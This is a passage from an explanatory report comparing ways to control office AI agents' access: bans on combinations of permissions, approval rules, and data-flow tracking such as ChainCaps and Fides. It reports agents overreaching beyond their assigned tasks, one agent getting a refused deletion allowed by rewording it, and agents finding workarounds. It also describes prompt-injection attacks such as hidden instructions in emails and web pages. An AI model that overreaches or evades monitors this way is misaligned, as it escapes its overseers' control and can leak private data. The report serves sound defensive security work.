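Ravindran and Deochake (2026) did label their cases in *ToolGuardian*, though they had few. They took eight harmless tools and made a malicious version of each that looked the same to its user. The strictest of their three screening methods, a scoring program, rejected all eight malicious tools but also five of the harmless ones. A set of logical rules rejected seven malicious tools and two harmless ones. One of those two was an administrative tool that could start programs, run code and capture the screen, an alarming combination that an administrator may well need.

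The researchers also wrote 20 short scenarios, eight of which combined several actions. With its full rules, the scoring program classified all 20 correctly. Without the rules about combinations, it classified each individual action correctly but let four harmful workflows through. The perfect score means little because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together. The four misses are better evidence, since they show that checks on individual actions didn't make up for the missing rules.

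Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, come closest to a larger-scale measurement of both the attacks blocked and the ordinary tasks lost. Their software checks every tool call an agent proposes. Among other checks, it refuses a permission that would complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in that session. They tested it on AgentDojo, a widely used test with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. Attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded 45.6% of the time without the software and 5.1% with it. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 33.2% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On a second test, InjecAgent, that share fell by 11.7 points for GPT-4o and 5.9 for GPT-5.4.

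Those losses are much smaller than Microsoft's block rates might lead a firm to expect. However, the ban on combinations is only one of seven conditions that a call must meet. Another condition checks that a payment's recipient didn't come solely from untrusted text, which could stop many attacks without any ban. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao didn't run the benchmarks with the ban switched off, so nobody knows how much the ban contributed to either result. They could also see the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the rules, so the rules were unlikely to forbid anything the tasks needed. A firm doesn't have that advantage, because it can't list all of next year's tasks in advance.

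Their policies also forbid 9 of 55 pairs in banking and 6 of 28 in customer service, far fewer than Microsoft's. A program that checks the rules before use found that nobody could delete a customer record under the customer-service policy, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded. A firm could catch that sort of mistake before anyone loses work to it.

Combining policies can increase false alarms even when the overall rate stays low. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026), a system that combined policies intervened wrongly 4.2% of the time, compared with 2.1% for simpler rules based on roles and lists of permitted actions.

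### Mistakes that can and can't be undone

Schneider and colleagues defend their high block rates by arguing that blocking a legitimate set of tools does less lasting harm than permitting a harmful one. The user can see which policy caused a refusal, and the policy's owner can correct it, but a harmful set may leak confidential data, which can't be recovered. They conclude that a gate should block when in doubt, and that running theirs in every session is a safe default. OpenAI also warns that disclosure can't always be undone.

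There is some evidence that people can find and fix excessive limits. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) compared the access limits for agents in six departments of an invented company with 600 realistic tasks. In 46 instances, a task needed a permission that the department's agents couldn't have. After Noyan revised the limits and the company policy, three of these instances remained.

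But these corrections can recreate the original danger. One revision gave agents in the data department access to incoming email and web requests, each of which made sense for some task. Combined with the database access their work involves, this gave the agents private data, untrusted input and an outbound channel. Noyan's design has a separate ban on combinations, meant to prevent this, but Noyan hasn't yet tested it.

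Complaints also tend to make policies looser, because users complain soon after the gate blocks their work, but nobody complains about a harmful combination it permits until something leaks. Schneider and colleagues give a central security team control of the minimum standards because, they note, a tool's developers usually want the most permissive policy that lets it run smoothly. Without such a team, a firm that starts with strict rules may gradually loosen them in response to complaints.

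The argument also compares one mistake of each kind without considering how often each happens. Suppose, using invented figures, that a ban removes a 1% monthly chance of a leak that would cost the firm £50,000, including the harm from never getting the data back. The ban saves £500 a month on average. If it also blocks 40 legitimate tasks a month, and each costs the manager £20 of extra time, it costs £800 a month. A permanent harm therefore doesn't automatically justify a ban, though a firm that couldn't survive the leak might still reasonably pay the extra £300.

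An assistant can't always make up work that a policy blocked, either. If it had to send the accountant a figure by Wednesday, correcting the policy on Thursday doesn't help.

How much work a refusal prevents depends partly on what the agent can do next. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, tested a gate whose refusals list ways to proceed, such as completing an earlier step or getting approval for that one action. An agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of 200 runs of office tasks. Without those suggestions, it completed 35%. No attack succeeded in either version, so the extra refusals did not measurably improve safety. A firm that bans a combination should at least tell the manager which grant to disconnect or whom to ask.

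Schneider and colleagues suggest dividing a blocked job into shorter sessions that each pass the check. The assistant could look up a tax rate in one session and open the payroll folder in another. This helps only if the sessions can't pass free text or private data to each other, as they could through shared memory. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated a related arrangement in which sensitive labels spread between agents and are never removed. Dividing the same work among more agents reduced the share of tool calls that a sensitive label affected, but no arrangement eliminated the problem. In the best-performing arrangements, the number of connections to monitor grew roughly with the square of the number of agents.

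### Where the blocked work goes

The argument about recoverable mistakes is weakest when people bypass the gate. OpenAI warns that controls that hinder legitimate work can push users towards "less governed alternatives". If the manager can't use the assistant to draft a payroll summary, they may paste the salaries into a personal chatbot, and the firm can't undo that disclosure by lifting the restriction later.

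A simple calculation shows when this defeats the purpose. Let H be the expected monthly loss without the ban, s the share of the affected work that moves elsewhere, and k how many times riskier the other tool is for the same work. If the ban itself is perfect, the expected loss after it is

s × k × H.

The ban reduces the loss only if s is below 1/k. If the replacement tool is three times as risky, the ban increases the loss once more than a third of the work moves to it. In the payroll example, where H is 20 records a month, moving half the work would raise the expected loss to 0.5 × 3 × 20 = 30 records a month.

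Surveys show that people often use unapproved tools, but they don't measure how much of this use is caused by bans. In *Shadow AI in government*, Butler (2026) writes that 27% of government professionals report using AI tools their organisation hasn't approved. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees in which between a fifth and a third used AI outside their IT department's control. According to the article, the main drivers are a lack of suitable tools and training.

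Dynamic Business reports an even higher figure from Gartner, which surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in early 2026. Among employees whose company already provided AI, 88% also used personal AI tools for work, mostly to save time. Much of this would presumably happen under any policy, so a firm can't attribute all of it to its ban. It needs to measure how much the use of other tools rises after the ban starts.

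Some people do the work by hand. In a WalkMe survey of 3,750 executives and employees, reported by Fortune (2026), 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in this way in the past 30 days. Fortune attributes this largely to fear of being replaced, so the survey is weak evidence about the effects of restrictions. Working by hand avoids the agent's risks, but the firm loses the benefit it wanted from the assistant.

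Agents can find workarounds too, as the coding agent at PocketOS did, and a shell can often replace a removed tool.

### Standing rules that hand the decision back

Yan's August 2026 study provides the best evidence on how people use categories when they write the rules themselves. Its 113 participants were split into three groups and supervised the same simulated day, in which 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the assigned tasks. One group of 34 people decided on every action. In the second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

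| | Approve every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules clearly reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably reduce the total time. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

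The rules protected people poorly because most of them only required the agent to ask first. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when the agent asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

People in this group also approved more of the overreach they saw, 66.8% compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. Part of the difference may come from selection, because anyone who chose "never" for a category didn't see its prompts. But counting all 31 actions that "never" blocked as refusals would still leave approval at 57.8%. Yan's data can't explain the rest. Perhaps people felt they had already been careful when they set the rules.

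Participants often approved actions they had earlier said the agent should never take. In 56 cases, a participant had ruled out an action before the task, then set its category to "ask" and was later asked to approve that action. They approved it in 24.

These results weaken the case for any category-wide control that relies on asking a person for approval. The Rule of Two, for example, allows an agent with all three properties to keep working if a person supervises it. A firm that carefully labels its access grants but sends each forbidden combination to the manager for approval may get little more protection than it had before, even without approval fatigue.

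The study provides much less evidence about firm limits. Its 16 "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions and 11 required ones. The ten rules covering private information blocked 20 overreach actions and no required ones, because no assigned task needed that information. The other six blocked 11 of each. Firm limits therefore worked well only where the category separated overreach from required actions.

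Yan also judged single actions, and no rule depended on what else the agent could do. The agent overreached on its own initiative, with no attacker involved. Nineteen of the 35 people in the standing-rules group joined after random assignment had ended, but the gap between standing rules and approving every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among people assigned at random.

### An experiment on firm limits

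A direct test would randomly assign many people to different gates, with the same office assistant and the same few weeks of work. Noyan proposes adding restrictions in layers, starting with none, then limiting access by role, then by task, and finally banning combinations. Comparing the last two stages would isolate what the ban adds to least privilege. Another group should have the same ban with "ask" instead of refusal, to test whether Yan's result also holds for combinations.

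Each harmful task should have a harmless counterpart that looks similar. *AgentTrap* (2026), which tests agents that use third-party add-ons, does something similar with 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones built to resemble them. For the assistant, the harmless task might be an email in which the accountant asks for the March payroll total. The harmful version would also contain a hidden instruction to attach every salary. Some harmful tasks should need fewer than three kinds of access, so that the researchers can count what the ban misses. One example is a web page that prompts a fraudulent payment request. The people who label the outcomes should not have seen the ban, since they might then call a combination harmful merely because a rule forbids it.

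Real attacks are too rare to wait for, so the researchers would have to plant them. If none of n independent planted attacks succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. If 300 attacks all failed, for example, the success rate for attacks of the same kind would probably be below about 1%.

To measure workarounds, the test should use invented salaries and let participants keep the other tools they normally use. The researchers could then record how participants handle the blocked work and compare that with how the group without a ban handles the same work. They should also record whether the agent itself produces the forbidden effect through another tool.

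One firm with one assistant can't run all this, but it can try the ban without enforcing it. In Noyan's "observe-only" mode, the agent keeps its access while the software records every action the rules would have blocked. After a month, the manager can mark which of those actions were legitimate. If 57 of 60 were ordinary replies to the accountant, the firm should write a narrower rule before enforcing it. The assistant remains unprotected during that month, and the list won't include any workarounds, because the software hasn't blocked anything yet.

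## Tracking data instead of restricting the combination

If most of the work a ban would stop is ordinary replies to the accountant, the firm can instead let the assistant keep all five grants and limit where each piece of data may go. The payroll folder would have its own rule, such as "only the manager and the accountant may see this", and software would apply that rule to the figures and anything the assistant makes from them.

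Data-flow tracking, which security researchers call information-flow control, restricts an agent based on what it has actually read and is about to send, whereas a category-wide control considers everything it could read and send. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of a coding assistant that can reach both public and private code. The assistant can handle a stranger's bug report, or work on the private code, without interruption. The software intervenes only when the assistant has read both and then tries to post something in public.

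### How ChainCaps limits where data may go

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and gives every piece of data a budget, which is the set of destinations the data may still reach. Each destination combines an operation with a scope, such as sending email to the accountant's address. A wide scope includes the narrower ones inside it, so permission to write anywhere in a reports folder covers its subfolders.

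The firm first writes a description of each tool, called a manifest. The manifests set a starting budget for each source of data, list what each tool can do to the outside world, and cap the budget of each tool's output. The program then follows three rules:

1. **Start.** Data from a source o gets that source's starting budget, Init(o).
2. **Combine.** When a tool t makes a new value y from the values x₁ to xₖ, the new budget is B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ). The symbol ∩ keeps only the destinations that every set contains, and Pass(t) is the cap in the tool's manifest.
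3. **Check.** Before a tool acts on the outside world with the arguments a, the program works out which destination the call needs, Req(t, a). It allows the call only if that destination is in the budget of every value that contributed to a.

Suppose the manager asks the office assistant to summarise the firm's payroll data together with wage news from the web. The firm allows payroll data to appear only on the manager's screen, and the summarising tool adds no further limit.

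| Data | Show to the manager | Send by email | Put in a web request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll data | Yes | No | No |
| Web news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | No | No |

The assistant can show the manager the summary but can't email it, no matter how often it rewords the text. The same rule handles many cumulative violations, because a file made from restricted records keeps their budget even if its name is harmless.

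This budget is too strict for the firm, which wants the accountant to have the payroll figures. The firm can add the accountant's email address to the payroll budget as an allowed destination. The summary can then be emailed there too, since the news may go anywhere. The assistant can now answer the accountant while the manager is in a meeting, but it still can't email a stranger. Microsoft's compositor would block the payroll folder and the email tool from being in the same session.

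The firm can't as easily give the accountant the monthly total while withholding individual salaries, because the assistant calculates the total from the salaries and the total can't have a wider budget than the salaries do. Either the payroll software has to export totals as a separate source, or somebody has to authorise an exception. ChainCaps handles exceptions with a signed token that works once, for one request and one set of data.

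### The non-amplification theorem

Jiang and colleagues prove that combining data can't give it a new destination. If ChainCaps allows a call without an exception, then

Req(t, a) ∈ Init(o) for every source o that contributed to a.

A message can go only to destinations that were in the starting budget of every source behind it. The second rule makes each new budget the intersection of its inputs' budgets, so a destination missing from any source's budget stays missing, however many steps separate that source from the message. The third rule then allows only destinations in the final budget.

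As Spera showed, two safe sets of grants can still be unsafe when combined. The theorem rules out one consequence of this, that data restricted to certain destinations can reach a forbidden one through a series of permitted steps.

The guarantee holds only if every relevant tool call passes through the program, the manifests describe sources and destinations correctly, and the program can detect the data moving. It doesn't cover tools whose behavior differs from their description, secrets encoded in the timing of actions, or operating system activity that the program can't detect.

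Nobody can reliably tell which part of a language model's context influenced which word of its answer, so ChainCaps keeps one budget for the whole context. That budget shrinks whenever restricted data enters, and it applies to everything the model writes afterwards. Once the assistant has read the payroll folder, even a note about lunch has the payroll budget. The assistant can't look up a tax rate at that point either, because the model would have to write the web address. It has to visit the web before it opens the payroll folder, much as under Meta's one-way switch, although it can still email the accountant afterwards.

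Resetting the context budget between tasks reduced false alarms from 45% to 20% on a set of difficult but harmless jobs. But if the assistant has persistent memory, a reset is safe only if each saved note keeps its own budget. Otherwise, a salary saved on Monday would carry no restriction when the assistant read the note on Friday.

### How well ChainCaps worked

Jiang and colleagues tested 56 attacks and 26 ordinary jobs on five models, running each task three times with ChainCaps and three times without. They counted an attack as successful if restricted data reached a destination outside its budget or was used to authorise an action there.

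| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with it | Ordinary jobs completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

Every model completed all the ordinary jobs without ChainCaps, so the protection prevented very little work. The 20% false-alarm rate on difficult jobs suggests that a firm whose tasks often mix restricted and public data would lose more work. The researchers chose tasks that concentrate on dangerous combinations, so the figures without ChainCaps don't estimate how often agents leak data in real offices. Newer models have replaced all five models tested, but the checks don't depend on a model's judgement.

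The intersection rule contributed most to the result. When Jiang and colleagues removed it and replayed 163 recorded runs, the share of attacks the program blocked fell by 17 percentage points. Removing the context budget lowered it by 7 points. The full program also stopped all 14 attempts to get around it in an exercise designed for that purpose, including attempts to widen a budget by passing data through extra steps.

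The remaining failures mostly involved scripts, shells and hidden instructions. An agent might write a script that runs later, or pass data from one shell command to another. ChainCaps can detect when the agent starts the script or command but can't track the data inside it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that such cases require monitoring the operating system or the network.

### Fides: who may read and who may have written

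*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system that gives each piece of data two labels. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether an outsider could have influenced it. When data is combined, only those allowed to read every source may read the result, and the result is untrusted if any source is.

Microsoft illustrates the reader lists with an assistant that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also written to Alex. Once the assistant has read both messages, the reader list for anything it writes is {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking, which prevents an accidental leak. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the assistant could reply to him without asking.

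The trust label protects against fraudulent payment requests that start on a web page, which ChainCaps handles only indirectly. The email making such a request contains no private data, so a budget for payroll data doesn't restrict it. Fides can still block the email because untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. For ChainCaps to do the same, the firm would have to remove the accountant from the budget of every web page, which would also stop the assistant from sending the accountant a summary that draws on the news.

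A rule this strict would stop most useful work if the main model read untrusted text directly. Fides can put the text in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name. If a user asks the main model to summarise three emails and send the result to a colleague, it passes the variable to a second model, which has no tools and writes the summary. The main model then forwards the summary without reading it. An instruction hidden in an email can spoil the summary but can't change the recipient.

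Some tasks depend on what the text contains, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. The second model can then answer just yes or no, which makes it very hard for an attacker to pass on instructions. A false "yes" could still create an unwanted calendar entry.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. A basic agent without checks fell for 152 attacks. With checks on the labels, no attack succeeded against either Fides or the basic agent, after a manual review discounted a few that the benchmark had counted. The advantage of Fides was in the amount of work it completed. These are simple averages of the results in AgentDojo's four settings:

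| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 84% |
| Basic agent with checks | 42% |
| Fides, no checks | 61% |
| Fides with checks | 50% |

Most of the drop from 84% to 50% happened before any check blocked anything. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, so a better model should lose less. With OpenAI's o1, Fides's lead over the basic agent with checks rose from 8 points to 16. Other losses were intentional, because many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which Fides is meant to prevent.

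The security score was perfect partly because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A firm doesn't know in advance where an attack will come from, so its labels may miss some fields.

Fides also tracks only the data an action contains, but an observer may learn something from the action itself. If the assistant writes to a pension provider only when someone's salary passes a threshold, the provider learns about the salary even from an empty message. Costa and colleagues considered preventing such leaks but judged that doing so would forbid almost any public action after the agent reads private data. *SPA* (2026) goes further by labelling decisions as well as data, so anything an agent does for each item on a private list takes on the list's label.

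Jiang and colleagues report that, on recorded runs with GPT-5.1, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% of the attacks, compared with 16.1% for Fides and 10.1% for PFI, a system that isolates tools from each other. But they modelled one central idea from each of Fides and PFI instead of running the systems themselves. For Fides, that idea was a single sensitivity label per value. The real Fides can use lists of readers, and intersecting those lists is very close to intersecting budgets. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that a list of destinations can express more than a single label can.

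The 59.5% also looks worse than it is. All the percentages in the comparison match whole numbers out of 168, which is 56 attacks run three times, so they probably include runs where the model never attempted the attack and there was nothing to block.

### AGATE and ToolGuardian

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps fingerprints of the text and values an agent reads and searches for copies in what the agent sends. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance guide tells an agent to put a "deployment check" value, which is really the server's password, from a local file into a public internet record. AGATE can recognise the password in the outgoing request and trace it to the file.

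AGATE also checks who authorised an action. A saved claim that the manager approved all future refunds does not count as approval, because approval has to come from the software around the agent. Each approval applies to one exact request and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. This helps protect against preferences planted in memory.

The evidence for AGATE is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues collected 153 records of attacks, but these mainly show how agents behave without AGATE. They also ran 63 scenarios with AGATE, twice on each of two platforms, but it could block actions on only one of them. In 12 scenarios about business tools, agents on the platform that only recorded actions made the call the attack aimed for in all 12, compared with 2 on the platform that could block actions. The platforms differ in other ways, so this gap doesn't measure AGATE's effect.

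One of those two calls was legitimate. In the other, AGATE refused a request to delete email permanently, then allowed it after the agent changed the wording. Copy-matching would have the same weakness with payroll data. If the assistant wrote that the director earns "roughly six thousand a month", the text might match nothing in the folder. The method also led to at least one refusal in 6 of 11 harmless file tasks, though Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of those tasks the agent still finished.

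ToolGuardian, by Ravindran and Deochake, applies rules to the order of an agent's actions rather than tracking individual values. It collects facts about what each tool can do from the tool's description, its activity in the operating system, trial runs and source code. For example, the rules let an agent query a database or update a project page on an outside service, but they block the update if it follows the query, because the records could end up on the page. ToolGuardian is therefore closer to a category-wide control that takes account of order. It can also be restrictive. With all four kinds of evidence, the logical rules admitted none of the eight harmless tools tested without conditions.

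The differences show up if the office assistant reads the payroll folder and then tries to email a stranger. The table covers the case where the labels are correct and the firm has approved the email tool.

| System | The email contains a reworded summary of salaries | The email contains only public news |
|---|---|---|
| ChainCaps | Blocks it | Blocks it, because the model wrote it with payroll data in its context |
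| Fides | Blocks it | Can allow it, if the payroll data stayed hidden in a variable |
| AGATE | May miss it, because no passage matches | Allows it |
| ToolGuardian | Blocks it | Probably blocks it, because the order of actions is the same |

### When restrictions spread too far

The blocked news email is an example of label creep, in which restrictions spread to data that doesn't need them. Labels combine but never disappear, so a long session has fewer and fewer permitted destinations. Gregory and colleagues found in a simulation that the avoidable part of this loss grew as tasks went from 4 tool calls to 20. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents, instead of distributing them among the agents, reduced the total loss in every arrangement they tried.

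Kravchenko and colleagues let an agent open a temporary copy of its session, read the risky material there, and bring back only an answer in a fixed format. A support agent could read a public web page this way and return a ticket number and a severity level. The main session keeps its old label because the page's text never enters it. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of office tasks with this feature and 56.5% without it.

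Limiting an answer to a fixed form works better against hidden instructions than against leaks. An order to email the salaries, hidden in a web page, can't fit into a field that accepts only a severity level. But a salary is a number, so a form that accepts numbers can leak one. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let the firm decide whether such an answer may be shared more widely than the data it came from.

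Finer labels also reduce label creep. *SPIDES* (2026) labels each element of a web page separately, so a stranger's review needn't affect the rest of the page. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. It removed significantly more label creep than six of seven alternative methods while keeping the labels in almost all the attack cases. That is a good result for a statistical method, but a firm that uses Sightline gives up the guarantee that ChainCaps proves.

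### The cost of labelling

All these systems depend on someone describing the tools and data correctly. Jiang and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving ChainCaps manifests of different quality.

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People without guidance | 27.3% | 50% |

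Poor manifests let most attacks through and also blocked half the legitimate work. The percentages are consistent with a test of as few as 11 attacks, in which ChainCaps would have blocked 11 with manifests written by experts, 10 with a checklist and 3 without guidance. The difference between experts and a checklist may therefore be a single attack, but the drop without guidance is too large to dismiss even in a test that small.

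The manager of a small firm could easily make such a mistake. Fetching a web page looks like reading, so the manager might describe the web tool as one that sends nothing. ChainCaps would then have no destination to check, and the assistant could leak a salary by putting it in a web address it requests. The program automatically checks for common errors, such as a scope that permits everything, but it can't determine what a tool does.

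The work also grows with the number of tools. To connect an existing service to Microsoft's experimental labelling software, someone has to specify the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for the tool. A mail service with separate tools for searching, reading, drafting, sending and deleting would require these three steps five times.

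Toolmakers could do more to label data. According to *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), the Model Context Protocol offers only minimal, optional annotations, so an agent's software can't rely on receiving labels. The paper proposes making them compulsory. GitHub's connector can now mark content from public projects as public and untrusted, and content from private projects as private and trusted. These labels are approximate, because an employee can paste a stranger's text into a private project.

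Microsoft suggests a simpler method for services without labels. The software can treat data from any tool that requires a login as private and data from any tool that reaches the open internet as untrusted. This takes hardly any work, but the labels are as coarse as those of a category-wide control. They don't list who may read the data, so the software can't use them to distinguish the accountant from a stranger.

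In most of the research designs that Wang and colleagues reviewed, developers or administrators write the labels. A few rely on the agent's user to write them, which assumes the user knows which tools to trust. The manager of a small firm may have to fill all three roles.

Someone will eventually forget a label, so the default matters. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental version of Fides for developers, data from an unlabelled tool counts as trusted and public, but Microsoft's documentation gives the default as untrusted and public. The documented default is safer against hidden instructions, but either one would treat an unlabelled payroll folder as public, so a firm using this software should change the default to private. The software also has an observe-only mode like Noyan's.

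### When tracking can replace a ban

Tracking can replace a ban on the combination if the firm is worried about certain data reaching the wrong people, all that data is labeled, and every outbound channel passes through the check. The office assistant comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since it has no shell and can send data out only through web requests and email. If the firm labels the payroll folder, each email and each saved note, tracking can stop leaks to strangers through all five unsafe pairs while the assistant continues to answer the accountant.

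The firm still has to trust the destinations it permits. If the accountant is allowed to receive the budget, anyone who has taken over the accountant's account can receive the salaries in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that authentication establishes where a message came from but doesn't make it safe.

Unlabelled data is the most common reason to keep a ban on the combination. Nobody at PocketOS could have set careful limits on the stray access token without knowing it was there. If a firm doesn't know what is in a folder, it should treat the whole folder as private or keep it away from any agent that can send data out.

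A ban is also the better choice when an agent can act where the monitor can't see, as with most shells and with scripts that run later. Even an ordinary tool can have delayed effects. Zhang and colleagues recorded one that appeared about 25 seconds after the tool finished, with no matching log entry. A tool that reads and sends in a single step is easier to handle. Kravchenko and colleagues work out the label the data will have after the read and check it before the tool starts. For a shell with network access, it is simpler for the firm to forbid the agent from also having private data.

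Neither kind of control works well for facts that a model infers. Suppose the firm lets a supplier see the two monthly totals and the welcome email that together reveal the director's salary. If the assistant works out the salary, it is allowed to send the figure to the supplier. The theorem still holds, since the supplier was in every starting budget. But the inferred fact needs a narrower budget than any of its sources has, and intersection can't produce one. A ban prevents the leak only if it covers all three records, so someone has to notice what they reveal together and restrict at least one of them.

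Finally, some harmful actions don't move any sensitive data. Trust labels can stop the fraudulent payment request, but not a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which involved no outsider's text. A budget on the access token might have prevented the deletion, but only if someone had labelled the token. For deletions and payments, the firm needs a limit on the action itself, such as a token that can't delete anything, or a rule that no agent may both change live systems and run without supervision.

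## Reviewing access again when the agent changes

The firm chooses a gate based on what the assistant can do on the day of the review. A few months later the assistant may be able to do more, even if nobody has granted it more access. The firm therefore has to decide in advance which changes make the approval out of date, and whether the assistant may keep working until someone has reviewed them.

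### How access grows after approval

Sometimes an update adds access. OpenAI warns that a read-only connector may later gain a write action or a new destination. This happened in April 2026, when new versions of the Box, Notion, Linear and Dropbox apps for ChatGPT added actions, including write actions. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* lists `files.content.write` and `sharing.write` among the new Dropbox app's permissions.

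Suppose the firm keeps its payroll folder in Dropbox and has chosen the arrangement that suits the manager best, where the assistant can freely use payroll, incoming email and memory but can't send anything. If an update lets the assistant share files with outside addresses, the payroll grant lets it send data out as well as read private data. Combining payroll with incoming email (1+2) or with memory (1+3) is now unsafe, even though the assistant still has the same three grants.

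According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, administrators can choose, for apps that support it, whether to enable all the actions an app adds later, only those that read, or none. Enabling only read actions can still add risk, because a new one can bring in private data or untrusted input, or even send data out, as web access can. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, the Google Drive app's newer actions for documents, spreadsheets and slides are off until an administrator enables them. They are on by default on the Business plan, which a small firm is more likely to have.

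An agent's memory changes through ordinary use. As the assistant's notes fill with private data and text from outsiders, the number of unsafe combinations rises from 16 to 20 without anyone having approved the increase.

An agent may also start a subagent, a second agent that does part of the job. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, a subagent inherits every tool available to subagents unless its definition restricts them. Most built-in subagents get fewer tools, but they inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends narrowing authority at each handover. This limits what the subagent can fetch for itself, but the main agent can still look something up and paste it into the subagent's prompt, as *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) acknowledges about its own design.

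Replacing the model doesn't change the assistant's access permissions, but it changes how easily an outsider can deceive the assistant. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. A report showing that the old model resisted 300 planted attacks is still valid after the switch, but it describes a model the assistant no longer uses.

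An agent's approval can become inadequate when people start using the agent differently, even if the agent itself stays the same. While the manager asks the assistant only to draft emails, a bad email stays in the drafts folder. Once the manager starts asking it to send them, the same mistake reaches the accountant, although the model, the tools and all five grants haven't changed.

### A fixed ceiling and a list of permitted changes

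Zhang and Zhang published a formal scheme in July 2026 for deciding when a grant should stay in force after changes like these. They distinguish an agent's competence (what it can work out or plan), its affordances (the actions its software lets it attempt) and its authority (what the surrounding system permits on the user's behalf). A better model may write a more persuasive email, and a new tool may let it try to send one, but neither is a reason to permit more recipients.

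Under the scheme, a grant fixes three things when the user gives it:

1. A ceiling B, the full set of effects that the grant can ever allow.
2. A starting level of active authority P₀, which lies within B.
3. A list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive, which Zhang and Zhang call a transition envelope.

Active authority can shrink at any time. To grow, or to swap one permission for another, it needs evidence of a kind that the grant specifies. In every case, the software applies the same limit:

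P = P(proposed) ∩ B.

Suppose the ceiling lets the assistant read payroll, save drafts and send the accountant the monthly total, but at first the assistant may only read and draft. After a good month, the software proposes letting the assistant send the total and write to suppliers. If the evidence is sufficient, the assistant may send the total. It can't write to suppliers unless the manager makes a new grant, because the ceiling never included that permission.

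The list of permitted changes applies separately from the ceiling. If a change isn't on the list, the software suspends the grant before the agent's next protected action, even if the agent can't do anything new. For example, if the manager accepted updates to one company's model, a switch to another company's model would suspend the grant, because the manager never agreed to let that model act.

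A simpler method is to tie the grant to an exact fingerprint of the agent's configuration, an approach that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) considers for agents that can modify themselves. Any change to the fingerprint then cancels the grant, so if it covers memory, every saved note would do so. Tying the grant only to the list of tools avoids this but misses a new model, a planted note and the move from drafting to sending.

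### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent can't take its effects beyond the ceilings that users have issued. The short version of the proof makes four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect has to pass through a monitor, the software that enforces the grants.
2. An action never does more than the monitor understood it to request.
3. All active authority, including any that the agent passes to a subagent, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
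4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

Let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor understands action a to request, and Eff(S, a) the effects it really has when the agent and its task are in state S. The monitor admits the action only if Req(a) is within the active authority P, so

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Every effect is therefore under the ceiling. A more detailed version in the appendix also requires a single grant to justify each action, so that an agent can't add two narrow grants together to excuse something neither allows.

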